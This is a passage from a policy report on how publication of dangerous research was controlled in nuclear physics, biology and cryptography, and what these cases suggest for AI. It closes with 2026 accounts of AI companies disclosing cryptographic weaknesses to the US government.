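- They doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting.
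- If others published first, they might struggle to raise money for research on nuclear power.
- They expected private manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

The French also believed that the secret was already out in America, because a press release had wrongly credited the Washington group with the French discovery. Most of the obstacles to a publication norm in AI were present in their decision to publish. Some of these might have been easy to remove. Weart suggests that the French would have taken the plan to restrict publication more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

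George Pegram, who ran Columbia's physics department, then decided that his group should publish too. Szilard blamed a misunderstanding. Rabi had learned that a physicist in Illinois knew about the Columbia results and concluded that they had leaked, but Szilard himself had told the physicist and sworn him to secrecy.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

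### The Breit committee

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in neutral America continued. By October, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*, researchers around the world had published almost a hundred articles on the subject.

Szilard now tried to hold back papers one at a time. In February 1940 he sent the *Physical Review* his own calculations for a reactor made of uranium and graphite, and asked the editor not to print them. He also used the paper to press the government, proposing to publish it unless officials asked him not to and took some action on uranium. In April he persuaded a doctoral student to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element,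 later named plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb, and he agreed to delay publication.

On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley on element 93, now called neptunium, which decays into plutonium. They had not connected their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested, and Weart thinks the protests helped settle the argument over secrecy.

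Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed a censorship committee that spring at the National Research Council, which advises the American government but is not part of it. The council set one up for all research of military interest and made Breit chairman of the subcommittee on uranium. In Weart's 1975 interview *Gregory Breit*, Breit recalled naming the subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium.

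*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account published in August 1945, describes the review process. An editor who was unsure about a paper sent a copy to Breit, who usually circulated it to the other five members. They decided whether the journal should print it, and Breit told the editor. They cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers.

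Within a year, 237 journals were cooperating with the wider scheme. Smyth gives no total for the papers that Breit's group handled, but says the number coming in fell almost to zero as physicists moved into war work. The best indication of scale is a March 1946 list by John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*. It contained 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that authors had voluntarily withheld during the war, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024).

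Breit told authors he expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. In at least one famous case, the authors did get credit. In early 1941, Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and their colleagues submitted two letters on the discovery of plutonium, which the *Physical Review* printed in April 1946. Seaborg and McMillan shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1951. Szilard had also suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing before they had made a name for themselves, but the government's uranium committee did not take this up.

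The scheme was voluntary, and physicists complied largely because of the war. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit while German troops were pursuing the remnants of the French army, and said he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

### From a voluntary scheme to a law

In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian describes a gradual move toward secrecy between 1939 and 1943. Individual scientists censored themselves, then journals restricted publication for the whole community, then civilian officials took over, and finally the army did. The people who set up each stage expected it to be temporary. Wellerstein also thinks that Szilard's failed campaign of 1939 helped bring about the later system, because it got physicists used to thinking about secrecy.

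Even after the war, the law on privately written papers was unclear. When Tate asked for advice about printing the withheld papers, Richard Tolman, who had led the Manhattan Project's declassification committee, replied that neither an author nor an editor had any legal duty to consult anyone. He added that a prudent editor would do so, in case a paper broke the Espionage Act.

The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created a category called "restricted data". It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what a new Atomic Energy Commission chose to release. Anyone who disclosed such data with reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help another country faced up to 10 years in prison. If they intended that result, the maximum was 20 years, or death in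 the worst cases.

The Act's definition covered data no matter who had produced it. The government can therefore classify information about nuclear weapons that private citizens work out for themselves, and it last did so in 2001, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It used this power in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Even before the Act passed, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania had started from Smyth's official account, worked out further details of the bomb and prepared a book, which displeased the War Department, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*.

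The Act bound only people subject to American law, though Britain passed its own secrecy rules the same year. Congress might have chosen differently. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, wanted controls to focus more on nuclear materials than on written knowledge. While a congressional committee was drafting the law, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's history of the subject, suggests that "restricted data" might never have existed without that leak.

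### Did the secrecy work?

The usual evidence that nuclear physics restricted publication is a measurement on graphite that Fermi withheld. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got 3.0 millibarns, which was low enough for graphite to work. He lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but did so after Pegram asked him to.

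In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite's neutron absorption at 7.5 millibarns, close to the maximum of 7.8 that a colleague had calculated would allow a chain reaction. The Germans gave up on graphite and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart wrote in 1976 that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

More recent work makes this less likely. In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) found that Bothe's graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. The graphite that American companies produced for the first reactor contained the equivalent of 1.4 parts per million. Another German physicist had detected the boron by April 1941, and the German army mentioned it in its February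 1942 review but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. The best graphite came from petroleum coke, a by-product of oil refining. Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry was short of coke of every kind.

The Germans could have suspected impurities about a year earlier if they had seen Fermi's figure, but they would still have lacked the coke. The figure was also partly luck, because errors in his method made carbon look better than his data justified. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

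Katja Grace reached a similarly modest conclusion in a case study of Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project on average but may have made little difference, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

The failure of secrecy in 1939 had more visible effects, since the French paper helped start official research in both Germany and Britain. Wellerstein considers the British research the real turning point for the American project, because in 1941 British scientists convinced American leaders that a bomb was feasible. If Joliot-Curie had agreed to stay silent, he might have delayed the Allied bomb project as well as the German one.

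A halt in publication can also reveal secret research. In April 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, wrote to Stalin. He had noticed that recent American, British and German journals no longer mentioned fission, and correctly inferred that scientists there were working on it in secret. Stalin approved a small project within a year.

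Flyorov's letter may not have been the reason the Soviet Union started its bomb project. Physics Today's *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (1990) reports that Igor Golovin, a veteran of the project, believed the letter may have played some role but thought the cause was unclear. The Wilson Center credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports on the Anglo-American work. Still, Flyorov's inference shows that withholding everything on a subject that used to fill the journals can itself reveal that secret work is under way. An AI company that suddenly stopped publishing on one topic could tip off its rivals in the same way.

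### What made control possible, and what AI has in common with it

War changed people's minds more than any argument did, and it gave physicists a simple way to decide who should not see a result. It also spread secrecy across most of the field without a treaty, because every major power had a military reason to hide its work. AI researchers have no equivalent. The United States and China are rivals, but Chinese companies win customers by releasing their models' weights. Many of the people who might misuse AI research are criminals, who live in every country, so sharing a result only with friendly countries would not protect it.

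**The field was small.** In March 1939, only the groups in Paris and New York were doing the crucial experiment on neutrons. AI is similar in that a few companies train the most capable models, but thousands of people elsewhere develop new methods.

**Editors controlled publication.** Nearly all important American physics papers went through Tate, so Szilard could reach most authors by persuading him. An AI researcher can post a paper or a model online without an editor's approval.

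**Materials were scarce.** Someone who had read every paper on fission still needed uranium, a suitable moderator and enormous factories to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, told Truman in September 1945 that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in its construction and manufacture. Advanced chips are a comparable bottleneck for training AI models, but a much weaker one once a developer has posted the weights.

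**The government became the main employer.** By 1942 nearly three in four American physicists were working on military problems, according to Time's *Science Hush-Hushed*. Officials could control what these physicists published through contracts and security rules. Most leading AI researchers, by contrast, work for private companies, which decide for themselves what to publish.

Breit's committee was working before the government employed most physicists, so state employment can't explain how the restrictions began, though it probably helps explain why they lasted. The voluntary scheme needed frightened physicists and cooperative editors. A sufficiently alarming event could frighten AI researchers too, but they would have more trouble finding an equivalent for those editors.

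## What do the rules on dangerous biology bind?

In the United States, nearly all the rules on dangerous biology govern which experiments a laboratory may do, how it must do them and who may fund them. Biologists who break these rules can lose their funding and, in some cases, go to prison. But once an experiment is finished, its authors and a journal mostly decide whether to publish it, so the rules are a less useful model for AI publishing than their penalties suggest.

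### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to pause the experiments that worried them most until scientists understood the risks better. These experiments would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but researchers appear to have complied.

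In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with a scale that matched riskier experiments with stronger containment. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed cabinet, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The group advised against a few experiments altogether.

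The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned this scale into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound whoever took NIH money. They are still a condition of NIH grants, and each institution they cover must register a biosafety committee with the agency, according to NIH (2026). NIH has enforced the guidelines. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without his university's approval, and NIH later took away some of his grants.

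Companies that took no NIH money could ignore the guidelines, though many promised to follow them. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s that would have covered everyone, but passed none.

Neither the moratorium nor the guidelines restricted publication. Berg and his colleagues described the hazard in one of the world's most widely read journals, which made sense because they mainly feared accidents, and a paper that explains a danger helps careful people avoid it. Researchers who fear deliberate misuse have more reason to withhold details, but biologists didn't face that problem on the same scale until 2011.

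### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two groups with US government funding investigated whether it could evolve to do so. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo. Both made viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

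The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the American government, reviewed both papers that autumn. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) notes that the board had no legal power over publication. In December it voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only if the details needed to repeat the experiments were removed, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Authorised researchers would get the full versions. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* calls the request unprecedented.

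In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues defended their research but agreed to pause it for 60 days. They later extended the pause to a year.

In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication instead of the planned removal of details. No one could work out how to get the missing details to the people who needed them, such as officials watching for the same mutations in wild birds. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, board member Ken Berns said the government had found that "they couldn't make redaction work" because no agency would take on the job.

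The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions of the papers, along with new data and a classified briefing. This time it unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

Kawaoka's paper was the easier case. His team had combined one H5N1 gene with genes from a different flu virus, and the hybrid killed none of the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. The board split over whether Fouchier's virus was both deadly and airborne. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that it did not appear to be both, so the paper would not enable misuse in the near term. The minority thought that the modified virus seemed as dangerous as its parent and that the paper was "immediately and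 directly enabling".

They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority expected knowledge of the mutations to help health officials recognise dangerous strains, and feared that other countries would stop sharing flu data if America seemed to be hiding useful information. The minority replied that wild viruses might evolve differently and that existing surveillance was too poor to catch an airborne strain in time. The 18 experts had access to secret intelligence but still couldn't agree on these factors, which are the ones in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework.

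The health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The Dutch government had more control over Fouchier than the American board did, and its export law was the strongest legal control on either paper. The government decided that sending the revised manuscript to *Science* counted as exporting dual-use technology, which requires a licence. Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether such papers need a licence, so it is still unclear how far the law reaches.

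The board concluded from the affair that scientists and officials should identify dual-use problems early in a project, rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication. By then, several people know the result and the authors have a great deal to lose.

### From a list of agents to a ban on funding

The American government adopted that approach on 29 March 2012, the day the board's second meeting began. Its policy covered federally funded research that met two conditions. The research had to involve one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins, and it had to be reasonably expected to produce one of seven effects, such as making the agent more harmful or easier to spread. A proposal to make H5N1 spread more easily met both conditions, while a proposal to read the genes of an H5N1 sample met only the first. Research that met both could still go ahead, but the funding agency had to decide whether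 it posed a serious risk of misuse and, if so, whether precautions would be enough. A 2014 policy gave universities and other institutions their own duties.

The list was easy to apply but could go out of date. The health department had separate rules for funding experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible. In early 2013 a different bird flu, H7N9, began killing people in China, and the department didn't extend those rules to it until August.

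In 2014 government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake, contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1 and found forgotten vials of smallpox. These accidents prompted the White House to pause funding that October for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or better able to spread between them through the air. None of the accidents had involved such an experiment, but they showed that even the best laboratories make mistakes.

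The health department lifted its pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a review of any proposal likely to create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Reviewers considered what the experiment might produce, regardless of the organism it started with. They also had to consider whether the new pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls this requirement the "No Blue Sky" principle and considers it the most important safeguard, because there is little point in studying a disease that would never exist outside the laboratory.

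Only four proposals went through this review in about seven years. The department approved two with changes, funded the harmless parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals surveyed said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Epstein suggests that either many of them misunderstood the definition or the review was missing most of the research it was meant to cover.

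The best-known dispute about coverage concerned NIH-funded work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. NIH decided that the project didn't fall under the pause or the later review, but required the researchers to stop and report to the agency if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. At a Senate hearing in 2021, Senator Rand Paul said that NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, denied it. Paul used the phrase for anything that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci meant only research that required that review. In January 2025 the health department barred EcoHealth Alliance, the American group that had passed the money to Wuhan, from federal funding for five years, partly for failing to monitor and report on the work properly.

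In May 2024 the government merged its rules into one policy, due to take effect a year later. It broadened the range of research that needed review but dropped the "No Blue Sky" principle. The policy never took full effect. On 5 May 2025, one day before the start date, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which ordered a replacement within 120 days and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

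The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was issued on 20 July, more than ten months late. It bars federal agencies from funding research that is likely to have one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes are close to the seven effects of 2012, but the policy covers any harmful organism instead of the list of 15 agents. If researchers think a proposal might fall under the ban, a new independent board has to confirm that it doesn't before an agency can fund it.

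Violators can lose their current grants and five years of future life-science funding, and their employers can also be penalised. Each grant must state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which is the wording of the law against defrauding the government. A university that falsely certifies that its research complies could therefore owe three times what the fraud cost the government, and an employee who reports it can receive a share of the money.

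The policy also affects research the government doesn't fund. A university that takes any federal life-science grant must check all its biology projects against the policy's definitions and report privately funded ones that might meet them. Purely computational work, including training AI models on biological data, is mostly exempt.

The policy is much less strict about publication. It says that journals "should consider" special review procedures for risky papers, and that authors should describe their precautions if a journal asks. ASPR's official summary, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, says the policy is not meant to stop anyone from publishing basic or applied research. The one indirect control is the risk management plan required for any project that needs the independent board's review. The plan can include warning a journal before submission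 or limiting what the researchers share, and breaking it breaks the terms of the grant. A funder can therefore restrict a particular paper in advance, but only for researchers who want its money.

In late July, NIH said that projects it had already paused would stay paused until it issued its own detailed rules, due by mid-November.

### Too weak for some critics and too strict for others

Critics who find the rules too weak mostly object that they cover too few people. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that no overarching federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program. It controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the work, but it doesn't cover what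 researchers publish.

A laboratory with private money and no listed agents is therefore largely free of federal rules. Trump's order called for a strategy on such laboratories within 180 days, but the deadline passed in November 2025 without one, according to the Washington Examiner opinion article *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*. The 2026 policy says only that officials will explore the problem and that a complete ban would need a new law. Congress could have extended oversight to private research in a 2022 law on pandemics, but limited it to federally funded research. In 2024, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarised the views of experts who wanted Congress to extend oversight to everyone.

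The rules leave a larger gap abroad. Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) note in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* that many countries still lack structures for governing this research. America now refuses to fund biology in "countries of concern" such as China. This avoids paying for dangerous experiments there, but it also gives up NIH's only influence over those laboratories, which was the conditions it could attach to grants.

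The opposite complaint is that the rules burden ordinary research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports oversight but says the banned categories are so broad that they will impede infectious disease research. Some of the paused projects support that view. About half of the 40 projects that NIH paused in 2025 involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Others studied antibodies and didn't use a pathogen directly.

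Researchers also say they run experiments because they can't predict the results. Epstein answers that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on predictions, because nobody can wait for the result before deciding whether to allow the experiment. This seems right, but it supports review better than it supports the heavy penalties now attached to wrong predictions. A scientist who could lose five years of funding has good reason to avoid any project the rule might cover.

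The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, gave the 2024 policy an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). He was much less sure about its replacement, telling *Science* that it could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). A funding rule can be both at once, because it can heavily burden a university studying tuberculosis and do nothing about a private laboratory making a more dangerous flu.

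### Mirror life

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one of them. Natural proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, for example, and natural DNA has right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would have all of these molecules reversed.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without setting off many of their defences. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably not be able to infect it either, so it might spread unchecked. The scientists thought that making one would take at least a decade. They recommended that researchers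 not try and that funders not support the work, unless new evidence showed that mirror life would be safe. Some of them gave up their own ambitions, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who stopped working towards a mirror cell.

Researchers met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to debate where research on mirror organisms should stop. The American policy of July 2026 then barred federal agencies from funding the creation of such organisms. The 2024 policy had covered modified and extinct pathogens, but not a new organism built from scratch. The norm against creating mirror organisms now binds scientists who depend on American federal money. However, 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reports that no government has passed a law against the research and that some scientists consider a ban premature.

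This norm formed before anyone had done the experiment or suffered an accident, so it is an awkward case for the view that binding controls need a disaster first. But following it also meant giving up unusually little, because no company was selling mirror bacteria and no laboratory was about to win a race to make them. The boundary is fairly clear, since the warning left scientists free to make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs. It would be hard to find an AI capability that is as dangerous and as easy to define, and that so few people want.

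The 38 scientists also restricted the experiment but not the information. They published a long technical report on why mirror bacteria would be dangerous, which could in principle give someone the idea of making them. Presumably they thought well-meaning scientists who continued the research were more likely to make mirror bacteria than terrorists who read the warning.

### What biology has that AI doesn't

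NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes the agency as the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. An American university that breaks NIH's rules can put a large part of its research budget at risk. No public agency has similar leverage over AI, because companies build nearly all the largest models. A government could still attach conditions to its AI grants and, as in biology, extend them to a university's privately funded research.

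At institutions under the NIH guidelines, researchers need approval from a local biosafety committee for certain experiments with modified organisms, in many cases before they start. The committee can ask questions, inspect the laboratory and demand changes while the plan is still easy to revise. In August 2026, NIH proposed widening the committees' remit from modified DNA to biohazards in general. Most universities have no equivalent committee for AI. They could set one up fairly easily, but its members would need to know which projects to worry about.

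The Federal Select Agent Program still regulates a list of biological agents, though the government has dropped the list of 15 it used for funding decisions. A scientist knows whether the laboratory has a listed agent such as anthrax, and an inspector can check the freezer. The closest thing AI regulators can count is computing power, which is a much poorer guide to danger.

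## Why did controls in cryptography and computer security stay mostly voluntary?

Cryptographers study the codes that protect messages and payments. Their hazardous results are mostly mathematics that one person can work out on paper, so they rarely need a laboratory or anything else an inspector could check. The American government tried to control such results in the late 1970s but got only a voluntary scheme, which faded during the 1980s. People who look for flaws in software built a different voluntary system that has lasted.

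### The dispute of 1977 to 1981

Until the 1970s governments did most of the serious work on codes, and they did it in secret. In America this work belonged mainly to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks the codes protecting them. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Three researchers at MIT devised the RSA encryption system the next year, and cryptography quickly became a field of academic research outside government.

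In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, an engineering society that published many of the new cryptography papers. He warned that publishing such work, or speaking about it at a conference attended by foreigners, might breach the arms-export rules, which classed encryption with weapons. Meyer signed as a private member, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee later accepted this.

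The letter had some effect anyway. MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper to the public while its lawyers studied the question. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two papers in his students' place because Stanford's lawyer thought a tenured professor could survive a long court case better than they could. The government prosecuted nobody, and MIT later mailed the copies.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, faced a firmer law. He had applied for a patent on an encryption device, and in April 1978 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on it at the NSA's request. Under a 1951 law, he could go to prison for up to two years if he discussed the invention with anyone not cleared to hear about it. The restriction was hard to apply in a university, where students and colleagues might already know the work. The university's chancellor, Werner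 Baum, protested, and the government withdrew the order within two months.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a settlement. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which included academics from several scholarly societies and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 it proposed a trial of voluntary review:

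1. The NSA would tell researchers which kinds of work concerned it.
2. Authors would send it relevant manuscripts before publishing them.
3. The NSA would reply quickly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
5. The author could then ignore both the NSA and the committee.

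Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that the restraints were unnecessary and would discourage good research. Banks and other businesses were starting to depend on computers, and open research was the best way to learn whether their codes were any good. He thought the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else.

Researchers seem to have sent the NSA a few hundred papers at most in the early years, and it rarely asked for changes. The scheme faded partly because nothing happened to people who ignored it. The field also grew quickly, with regular conferences in Europe and an international society from 1982, so the NSA was asking more and more people to cooperate who had no obligation to it. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. Somebody passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted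 it on the internet.

Voluntary secrecy worked better inside a single company. In 1974 IBM researchers designing an encryption standard found a powerful general technique for analysing codes. After talking to the NSA, the small group kept it secret for about 16 years, until two Israeli academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, found it independently and published it around 1990. IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed the earlier discovery in 1994.

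In the 1990s the government turned to controlling products. It limited exports of encryption software and in 1993 proposed the Clipper Chip, which had a back door. Government agencies would have held keys to people's communications (Castro, 2026, *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*). Matt Blaze, who later published the work on master keys for buildings, found a serious flaw in the system, and the government eventually abandoned it. By the end of the decade courts had begun to treat computer code as speech, and in 2000 the government relaxed most of the export limits.

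### How researchers disclose software flaws

Someone who finds a flaw in a program could publish it at once, which warns users but also tells criminals. Keeping quiet gives the maker little reason to spend money on a repair, since its customers bear most of the harm. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker first and the public after a fixed delay. It usually goes like this:

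1. The finder privately sends the maker a report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw.
2. If the maker doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many makers, the finder can ask a coordinator for help. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
3. The maker confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a repair, which the finder may test.
4. The maker releases the repair and credits the finder.
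5. The finder publishes the details, or does so when the deadline passes even if there is no repair.

CERT normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, though it may move the date if attackers are already using the flaw or the repair is unusually hard. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. Under rules it adopted in 2021, if the maker meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes 30 days after the repair so that users have time to install it. The deadline is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

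There is good evidence that publishing flaws puts pressure on software makers to repair them. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosing a flaw made its maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to repair the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018.

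Finders also have reasons to cooperate. They lose a few weeks, but they keep the credit, and many companies pay them for reports. The risk that someone else would find the flaw during the delay used to be fairly small. A 2017 RAND study of a private collection of flaws estimated that outsiders found about 6% of them within a year, while Herr, Schneier and Morris put the figure for other software at 15% to 20%. At those rates, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within 90 days is about 1% to 5%. Both studies predate AI systems that are good at finding flaws, so the risk is probably higher now.

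The system therefore works without a law in ordinary cases, but it solves an easier problem than AI's. The person who finds a flaw already plans to publish it and only has to wait. If the maker is slow to fix the flaw, publication is the penalty. Someone who posts a dangerous AI model has no equivalent maker to threaten.

Disclosing a security flaw gets harder when repairs are slow. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded an English court to stop three academics from publishing a paper on a weakness in the chips that keep a car from starting without its key. Drivers couldn't fix the weakness with a download. The paper appeared in 2015, after the academics agreed to remove one sentence.

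Governments have started to add duties, mostly for product makers. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of products with digital elements to have a coordinated disclosure policy and to fix flaws throughout a support period. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The Act set 11 September 2026 as the start date for these reports and 11 December 2027 for most other duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties do not govern when independent researchers publish.

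At least one country, China, has binding rules on when researchers may disclose security flaws. Since September 2021 it has generally forbidden people to publish details of a flaw before a fix is available, or to share those details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Makers must report flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. That December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because an employee had reported a serious flaw to the American foundation that maintained the software, and the company had not promptly told the ministry. Critics suspect that the Chinese government uses the reports to collect flaws for its spies.

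### What the AI companies found in 2026

In late 2026 AI companies had to decide what to do with flaws in encryption. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. But the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

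Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Both companies had promptly told the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and are unrelated to the four papers Anthropic published on 30 November. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but no immediate threat.

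This resembles coordinated disclosure, with the government in the maker's place. But everyone who uses the old encryption has to replace it, because no company can repair a mathematical weakness with an update. The companies have given no date for publishing the details. Under an order that President Trump signed in June, federal agencies have until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum encryption, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish by mid-2027.

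Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has a test for how urgent it is to switch to new encryption. Let *x* be the number of years that information must stay secret, *y* the years needed to switch, and *z* the years before an attacker can break the old encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, attackers will be able to read some information while it still needs to be secret, because they can record messages now and decrypt them later.

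Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for five years, the hospital needs four years to switch to safer encryption, and attackers will be able to break its current encryption in six. Records sent after the first year and before the switch are at risk, which is three years of records. If keeping the attack method secret delays attackers by two years, only one year of records is at risk. Withholding a method can therefore help even if someone is bound to rediscover it, provided the hospital uses the time to switch.

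### A pause that the NSA has not confirmed

The next dispute was over whether the companies should do this research at all. On 6 December, Axios reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government since the summer that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause, partly for fear that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

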